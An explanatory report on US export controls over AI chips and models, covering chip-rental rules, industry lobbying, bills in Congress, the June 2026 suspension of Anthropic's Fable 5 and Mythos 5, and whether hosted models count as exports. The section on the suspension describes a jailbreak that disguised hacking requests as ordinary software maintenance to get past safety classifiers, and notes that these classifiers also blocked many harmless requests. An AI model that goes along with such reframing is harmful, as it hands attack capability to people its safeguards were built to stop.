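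The Malaysian company must also find out who its customers are. BIS requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate direct and indirect ownership or control by persons in the embargoed countries. A start-up registered in Singapore might have a parent company in Beijing, or might be renting chips to pass the computing power on to someone else. The American exporter must ask similar questions about the data center before shipping.

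A second part of the rule requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if they file reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one. The exemption does not cover the first part of the rule, so Microsoft would still need a licence to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold from that data center.

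One provision brings Commerce's rules closer to ITAR. The EAR usually exempts foreign products with little American content, but Morrison Foerster notes that exporters cannot rely on this exemption if they know of a use prohibited under the new data-center control. A covered chip remains controlled inside a foreign-made server, as an ITAR-listed part does inside a foreign satellite.

The same document also deleted entry 4E091 by formally rescinding the Diffusion Rule. Since November 19, 2026, the Commerce Control List has had detailed entries for AI chips but none for AI model weights. BIS can still stop a particular transfer of weights with an is-informed letter.

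In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chair, Representative John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule, saying it closed a gap that China had used for years. The countries the rule named were less pleased. According to Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Singapore's government replied that it does not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws, and it began talks with US officials. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, cites a warning by Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, that the rule would reduce demand for existing and new data centers across Southeast Asia. If it does, Nvidia will lose some sales too.

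### What the companies asked for

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who can legally buy them, so every control has removed customers. When the Diffusion Rule appeared, Nvidia called it misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the chip controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. Huang also argues on security grounds that the United States keeps its influence over AI if the world's programmers build on American chips and software, whereas a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market in which to improve. Whether the controls did more to slow China's AI companies or to help its chipmakers is disputed. Nvidia has also said that the Chinese military has not bought its chips.

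The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, objected to the Diffusion Rule in similar terms. It also complained that the outgoing administration had rushed out a major change without properly consulting the industry.

Cloud companies buy Nvidia's chips and sell computing power abroad, and both interests have shaped which controls they oppose or support. In January 2025 Oracle, which had recently announced a $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, called the Diffusion Rule one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. In February 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted the rule's security standards for data centers but asked the new administration to remove the caps on middle-tier countries. He argued that customers there would turn to China if they could not count on American supply.

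Later that year Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer scarce chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported it, and Amazon reportedly told Senate staff that it did too. The bill would have given these cloud companies priority over Chinese buyers without burdening them. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying the company did not deprive American customers in order to serve foreign ones.

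OpenAI sells access to models and, since 2025, has helped foreign governments and companies build data centers. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI plan, it suggested keeping the three tiers of countries but changing their purpose. The top tier would include far more countries if they committed to using AI democratically, and China would remain shut out. This would help American AI spread faster than Chinese AI and let OpenAI build in more places.

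Anthropic has asked for stricter chip controls than any other large AI company. In April 2025 it told the Commerce Department that it supported the Diffusion Rule but wanted a lower limit on how many chips buyers in middle-tier countries could obtain without a licence, and more money for enforcement. It argued that computing power would largely decide who led in AI, and that AI would soon matter greatly to military strength. As evidence of smuggling, it cited cases in which processors were hidden in a fake pregnancy belly and packed alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these accounts as "tall tales". After the H200 decision, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling such chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

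Anthropic sells no chips, so chip controls cost it no sales. They also restrain its Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. But Anthropic has given up some revenue for the same policy. In September 2025 it stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, and Amodei later put the cost of cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party at several hundred million dollars. Anthropic's interest matches its stated beliefs, as Nvidia's does, so neither company's motives help much in judging whose security argument is better. Controls on models are a harder test for Anthropic because they restrict what it sells.

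### Nvidia's change of tone

Political pressure can change what a company does more than argument can. In August 2025 Nvidia published a statement against proposals to build remote shut-off switches or back doors into chips, saying these would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. By the end of that year it had developed software that could report a chip's location, but customers could choose whether to install it.

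In November 2026 Huang resigned after admitting an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. On November 17 Nvidia set up a board committee to oversee national security and export controls. The board reinstated Huang eleven days after he resigned, and members of both parties criticised the decision and called for tighter limits on China's access to chips, according to Reuters' *US legislators criticise Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (2026).

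Nvidia had resisted compulsory tracking, but on November 30, the day before Huang was due to begin testifying in Congress, it announced a wider compliance programme. According to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026), smaller cloud companies outside the United States must now use Nvidia's tracking software to prove where their chips are, and a new head of compliance will report to both Huang and the board. The software will also verify who is using the chips. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia said it would apply Commerce's licensing rule to data centers worldwide that serve restricted countries, and would support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers.

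### Bills in Congress

Several members of Congress want to put chip controls into law, partly so that a President cannot trade them away in talks with China. The GAIN AI Act failed in December 2025, when negotiators left it out of the annual defense bill. In 2026, supporters attached three other proposals to the Senate's version of the next defense bill.

The first bill, from Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, would require advanced chips to be able to report their location. Exporters would have to notify the government if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. A similar bill passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42–0 in March 2026. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, wrote to congressional leaders in September asking them to drop Cotton's bill. It argued that even the impression of deeper government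 control would make foreign buyers distrust American products. European satellite makers had advertised "ITAR-free" products to buyers with that concern. OpenAI and Google may not share every view in the council's letter. Roll Call, citing Axios, named Anthropic as the notable exception to the industry's lobbying.

Senator Pete Ricketts, also a Republican, wrote the second bill with members of both parties. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to seek matching controls from allies that make chip-making equipment. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own licensing rules to that country's companies. The Dutch government has objected on behalf of ASML.

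The AI OVERWATCH Act is the closest of the three to arms-export law. Its House version would give Congress time to review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, as it can with major arms sales. The chips would stay under the Commerce Department. Republican Senator Jim Banks secured the act's inclusion in the Senate defense bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

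In late September, the defense bill was stalled until after the November elections. A separate proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power to regulate the use of controlled technology over the internet, which the November rule covers only through controls on the chips.

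## What happened when the United States put export controls on Anthropic's models?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Commerce withdrew the order on June 30, after Anthropic tightened its safeguards and made promises about future models. The United States had never applied export controls to a particular AI model before. The government and Anthropic never agreed on how serious the danger was.

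### Before the launch

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract allowing it to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar" with a "God complex" (Fortune, 2026). Michael said on a podcast in March that he had feared a safeguard might stop the software during a military operation.

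President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in early March the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk". According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), no US business had ever received that label. The designation barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models and defense contractors from using them on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged it in court.

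Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown software flaws and combine them into a complete attack without human help. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access so they could repair their own software before attackers found the same flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using the model despite the Pentagon's designation.

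The administration and Anthropic then quarrelled again, this time over Glasswing. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The White House says it then threatened Anthropic with export controls, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had cut off access without any such threat. Herrera and Nolan, citing the *Washington Post*, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

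### June 9 to June 12

On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. The most important are classifiers, small AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set them to also block many harmless requests, and security professionals joked on launch day about how little Fable would do for them. The US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both tested Fable before its release.

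Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a "jailbreak". They presented security work as ordinary software maintenance, and Fable then helped with tasks it had refused when asked directly. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak.

On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the problem. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy had mentioned it on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials suggested he take it to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's side told Politico that the company was answering a request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials with concerns on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

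Senior officials met on Friday morning and then tried to reach Amodei. A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not explain. Amodei had three calls with officials, including Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

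The United States imposed the controls through an is-informed letter, and lawyers dispute whether the underlying rules cover a model that people use over the internet. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026). BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that BIS does not need formal approval from State, Defense and Energy for such a letter.

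### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as people abroad, so Anthropic could not comply just by blocking other countries, as it already did with China. A user in Ohio with an American bank card might be a German student. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check every user's citizenship or immigration status before their next message, and mistakes could have brought criminal penalties. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

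Fable had far too many users to check individually. Mythos had only a few approved organisations, but keeping it running for the American ones would still have been difficult because American banks and software companies employ foreigners. Each organisation would have had to identify its foreign employees before anyone could log in. When Commerce later let some organisations use Mythos again, it exempted their foreign employees as well.

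The order also kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using or working on the company's best models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that such a ban excludes most engineers at American AI laboratories, and puts the foreign-born share of technical staff at up to 70 percent. That figure overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are US citizens or hold green cards. Even so, losing a fifth of a team overnight is a serious problem for an AI company, and Anthropic had no time to reassign people.

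### What each side says happened

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's lead official on AI, gave its fullest public account the next day. Most other claims about the calls come from anonymous sources in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) and in Axios.

| Disputed point | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and people close to it | Evidence from others |
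|---|---|---|---|
| Whether officials first asked for cooperation | They spent hours "begging" the company to work with them, and the order was a last resort | Officials set a 90-minute deadline and never asked | None; the sources on both sides are anonymous |
| Whether Amodei refused to act | Amodei refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue | None |
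| How serious the bypass was | It gave access to a cyberweapon | It was narrow and exposed only routine defensive work | The one outside expert known to have read Amazon's report agrees with Anthropic |
| Whether rival models could do the same | Other models do not pass the bar that Mythos set | Weaker models found the same flaws | Many security experts say rival models do similar work |
| Whether the government had accepted the launch | Anthropic failed to "honor" a June 2 executive order on AI and cybersecurity | The government explicitly approved it | US and British testers examined Fable before its release |

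The two sides' accounts of Friday afternoon conflict less than they seem to. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, but the letter arrived almost three hours later. Both sides agree they were talking during that time. Officials may well have felt they were pleading while Anthropic felt it was facing an ultimatum.

Whether Amodei refused also depends on how the charge is worded. Politico's government sources say he asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing the model, so he evidently did not do what officials wanted that day. Sacks's stronger claim, that Amodei refused even to fix the flaw, has no support outside the government, and Anthropic fixed the flaw within three weeks.

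### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic and the government were partly arguing about different dangers. Anthropic judged the bypass by what it had produced, a few software flaws that other models could also find. Officials worried that a foreign intelligence service with more time might get much further than the researchers, who had got past some of Fable's safeguards within two days. Fable's safeguards were the only barrier between the public and the full hacking abilities of Mythos.

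The evidence on what the bypass produced favours Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris describes the results as the ordinary defensive work of finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs. Anthropic gave Moussouris the report, which is a reason for some caution, but Moussouris told *The Atlantic* that the company was not paying for the review (quoted in Willison, 2026).

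Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Moussouris acknowledges that the others had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is useful evidence about what rival models can do but much weaker evidence about what Amazon found.

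In a later comparison by Anthropic, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, did not mention this code. It described a demonstration that found a small number of minor, previously known flaws. Leaving out the code made Amazon's finding sound milder than it was, though the code doesn't weaken the comparison with other models.

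There is less evidence on the worry about the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic said that no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also said that no developer could yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so a government that recalled models over them would stop almost all releases. Neither point rules out that a skilled attacker could have combined several narrow methods or later found a universal one, which Anthropic itself expects someone to do eventually.

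The government has not published its own analysis. A White House official told Politico that staff consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Kessler told Congress that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When asked whether BIS had made that evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, researchers at the office Kessler named had a higher opinion of Fable's original safeguards than the order implied.

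*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Nobody has publicly confirmed the suspicion, which could refer to the telecommunications company or another case.

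### Was it retaliation?

Some observers immediately saw the order as punishment for the Pentagon dispute. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, thought restrictions on AI exports might sometimes be justified, but said the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about its motives. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, who had worked briefly on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether officials were targeting Anthropic or were simply extreme about national security. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute.

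The order's narrow target supports the suspicion. It named only Anthropic's models, although the company's rivals could reproduce what Amazon had found. Sacks had spent months accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering, and an administration official told Axios, "They screwed us."

Other facts point to a real security concern. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, which stood to lose money if the company suffered. The NSA had wanted controls because of the Glasswing list, which was separate from the Pentagon contract. Later in June, the government also asked OpenAI, which was on much better terms with the White House, to limit the launch of its newest model.

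Anthropic's own warnings made its position harder to defend. Officials had heard Amodei compare the technology's dangers to those of a nuclear bomb, and they were baffled that he would not switch off a model with a known weakness. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Anthropic could answer that it had built Fable's safeguards because Mythos was dangerous, but to accept that argument, officials had to trust the company's judgment of the safeguards.

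Bad relations probably made officials quicker to give up on persuasion and less willing to accept Anthropic's word that the flaw was minor. The public evidence does not show that officials invented the concern to punish the company.

### How the controls ended

Negotiations began that weekend. Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, but by Tuesday, June 16, the talks had stalled.

Commerce first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5. In a June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's own. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies could use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

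Fable stayed under export controls four days longer than Mythos, though it had stronger safeguards. The Commerce Department could name the organisations that would use Mythos, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable now also refuses more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. The first prediction was too pessimistic if Anthropic's figure is right, but the second was at least partly correct.

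Anthropic also made several commitments about its dealings with the government:

- It will give officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a wide release. Anthropic staff will work alongside the testers.
- It will investigate serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly and tell the government about them. Officials will also see its reports on attackers before publication.
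- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will help the government and other companies develop a voluntary security standard for the most advanced models.

Lutnick's letter set fewer conditions. Anthropic had to look for security risks and address them, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The last condition gave the government influence over models that Anthropic had not yet built, although the order covered only two models. Commerce could restore the controls if circumstances changed or if the company broke its commitments, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

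Four weeks earlier, the June 2 executive order had set up a voluntary system in which developers could offer the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next laboratory come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's process.

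Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can learn the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. It might score high on the fourth because the method was simple and the press soon described it. A shared scale could have made the discussion on June 12 more precise, but officials would still have had to accept rival models' abilities as a fair measure of danger.

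### Who lost access

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to "hundreds of millions of people". They lost access after less than four days and waited more than 18 days to get it back, though they could still use Anthropic's other models. When Fable returned, most subscription plans included it for up to half of a customer's weekly usage until July 7. After that, customers had to buy credits to use it.

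The shutdown also hurt the agencies the order was meant to protect. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost the model, although the agency may have kept earlier versions under separate arrangements. A US official told *The Economist*'s defense editor that the NSA's "red teams" had lost access too. These teams attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, and they had been using Mythos through Glasswing. If the *Washington Post*'s account is right, the NSA itself had pressed for the controls.

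Investors had reason to worry as well. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public earlier that month, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove notes that the government's power to switch off Anthropic's models would remain a risk to the sale. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank wrote that lasting restrictions would be bad news for American technology companies generally, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026).

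### Did customers go elsewhere?

Foreign competitors responded within days. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on June 13 and promoted it as free of borders. The next day, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The American defense contractor Palantir urged customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate. Some European politicians called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and argued that Europe needed its own AI.

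Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the three releases as responses to the order. The order plausibly prompted the advertising, but Z.ai could not have trained a leading model that quickly, so GLM-5.2 would have existed anyway. The makers of "ITAR-free" satellites spent years designing a product around American controls, whereas these companies mostly found a new selling point for products they already had.

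None of this shows how many customers switched. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. These figures show that American companies were already losing share on one platform, but not that the June order sped up the loss. Most of that period came before the order, and the Chinese models were also much cheaper. OpenRouter's users can change models easily, so they may not resemble a bank or ministry with a long contract. To measure the order's effect, a researcher would need to compare the same customers' spending before June 12 and after July 1, and allow for changes in price and quality.

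## Does existing law reach an AI model that people use over the internet?

US export law covers a copy of an AI model's weights, and it can cover particular answers that a model gives. It probably does not cover the mere use of a model over the internet, though the Commerce Department restricted such use in June 2026. No court has ruled on the question, but the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would settle part of it.

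Suppose an engineer in Lyon asks an American company's model how to cool a radar transmitter. The weights stay on a server in Virginia, but the answer travels to France and may contain information that US law controls. The engineer can also ask the model about anything else. A control on weights would not affect the engineer. A control on access would prevent the question. The effect of a control on outputs would depend on what the answer contained. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, uses this distinction between weights, access and outputs to assess the June order.

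### Weights

A model's weights fit the export rules best, because a company that sends a copy abroad transfers an identifiable item to an identifiable recipient, as it would with any technical file. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, calls the weights "the actual technology item itself".

The law is less clear about foreign employees in the United States. The EAR's deemed export rule does not cover object code, and one reason to exclude weights too is that people can't read them either. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues instead that giving someone direct access to the weights probably releases technology, because weights and a model's architecture together make up the whole working model.

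BIS deleted its control list entry for model weights in November 2026, but it could add another. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests a holding category, numbered 0Y521, for models above a published technical threshold.

A control on weights alone would mainly affect foreign employees who work on the model. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might be the researchers a company needs to fix the safety problem that worried the government.

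### The two legal grounds for the June order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before any export or transfer of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, "including deemed export", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order was not limited to weights, and Commerce had never before treated a whole model as controlled technology. By law, "technology" means information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify one. The EAR's definition of technology has included the word "models" since at least 1996, but it was not written with AI in mind.

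Lutnick relied partly on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An AI model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws plausibly qualifies. Cremean (2025) writes in *AI Export Controls* that Congress drafted the Act broadly so that agencies could deal with such technologies.

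The same section lists matters for officials to consider, including how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether they would limit its spread abroad. Anthropic's finding that a Chinese model could find the same flaws as Fable is relevant to the first. Lutnick gave no reasons in the letter, so outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce considered any of these matters.

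He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for concern about these agencies. But the order covered every foreign person in every country, whatever they wanted the model for, including a Canadian paralegal using Fable to summarise court filings.

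The government could defend a broad order by arguing that an intelligence officer can pose as a Canadian paralegal and that Anthropic had no way to tell them apart. That is a practical reason, but the regulation may still not permit such a broad order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, by a former State Department legal adviser, explains that Commerce has usually used is-informed letters for sales to specific buyers, and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

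### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions let Commerce control exports and transfers of an item. Neither makes using a model an export, which is the order's greatest legal weakness.

For years BIS had told cloud companies that remote use was generally not an export. BIS (2009) answered a company's question about renting out computing power over the internet. According to a summary of the opinion by DeButts (2014), a lawyer, the service falls outside the EAR if the provider does not itself export controlled software or technology. A customer who uses the rented machines to send a controlled file abroad is the exporter, and the provider doesn't have to police what customers do.

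BIS returned to the subject in 2011 to address deemed exports. In *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), Export Law Blog wrote that the logic of the 2009 opinion conflicted with ordinary export law and that there was "no clear victor" in the 2011 opinion. Under the 2011 opinion, according to National Law Review, a pure cloud provider makes no deemed export even if a foreign employee monitors controlled technology that a customer has created.

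The 2014 opinion addresses the situation closest to that of a hosted AI model. A company had asked BIS about an online store whose customers used all of a program's features in the cloud without downloading it. Mayer Brown reads the three opinions as consistently holding that remote access is not an export unless it transfers technology or source code. All three were still on BIS's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

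The opinions help Anthropic more on access to its models than on the models' answers, because an AI developer supplies the system that writes the answers, while a customer who rents a server supplies the data and often the program. National Law Review warns that a deemed export may occur if a cloud service includes technical data or technical assistance for a foreign user. A model that explains how to build a controlled radar component might well provide both.

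BIS's explanation of what counts as a "release" also favours Anthropic. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. According to Harvard Law Review, Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

The government's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If a developer can copy much of what a model has learned from its answers, access begins to resemble a transfer. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. Distillation also takes far more queries than ordinary users send. It might justify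 a control on accounts that behave like a rival laboratory's, but it does little to justify banning a student from asking a single question.

Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* is more sympathetic to the government's position. Export controls have always covered intangible technology, and officials who fear a dangerous release may prefer to stop it first and argue about the details later. This explains the urgency but assumes that a release was about to happen.

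In its November 2026 rule on rented chips, BIS controlled the hardware instead of the rental, which suggests some caution about calling remote use an export. But BIS has not conceded that remote use isn't one. The rule makes several claims, which Morrison Foerster describes as contestable, about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese companies remotely.

Sanctions law might not have served the government better. The Treasury Department already bans some cloud services to Russia under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, but that law does not let the President restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

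### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could give Commerce clearer authority over access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act 369–22 on January 12, 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. Policy Soup's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill as still in the Senate Banking Committee in August.

The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can license and penalise. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's physical location. The Commerce Secretary must also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The definition does not require the foreign person to be abroad, so it would seem to cover a German student in Ohio who uses a model on a server in Virginia.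 The definition also includes access that a company allows through negligence, but the bill would not lower the level of intent that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because only one chamber has passed the bill and Congress sometimes writes a law to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

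The Act would not have fixed every defect in the June order. Commerce would still have had to show that Fable was an item under its jurisdiction, and it would have needed a better reason for a worldwide ban than a regulation about the military intelligence agencies of particular countries. The bill requires Commerce to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, but not to get their approval. A private letter to one company might not count as such a regulation.

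### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

A customer's lawsuit gave the courts a chance to decide these questions. Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23, 2026, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion had employees in Canada and had built its product around Fable.

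Legion asked the court to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which the sanctions statute protects.

Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after the government lifted the controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question.

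Commerce withdrew the order without abandoning its legal theory. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks" and announced that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer needed a licence. Hoefer warns that individual enforcement decisions can add up to a de facto rule.

A future challenger would have a plausible case but could still lose, because judges usually defer to the executive on exports. In *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020), FedEx argued that the EAR denied it due process and went beyond the same 2018 Act. It lost in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia and again on appeal. An AI company or its customer could argue more narrowly that Commerce had misread the word "export" and contradicted its own published advice.

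### When an answer is an export

ITAR defines technical data, and the EAR defines technology, by what the information is for, not by whether an engineer or an AI model produced it. A usable design for a missile's guidance system is as sensitive in a model's output as in a leaked document. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes from these definitions that existing law covers some model outputs.

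The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the essay, tested whether publicly available models could produce such material. The researchers worked with an ITAR expert who had helped the State Department decide which products belonged on the munitions list. They asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of weapons and military equipment, and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

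These tests show that the problem exists, but the Institute did not measure how often models gave such answers or build anything to check whether the information was correct. It also withheld the categories so that nobody could use the results as a guide, which prevents other experts from checking the classifications. The State Department has not ruled on any of the answers. On the other hand, the tests used plain questions, and a determined user would probably have obtained more.

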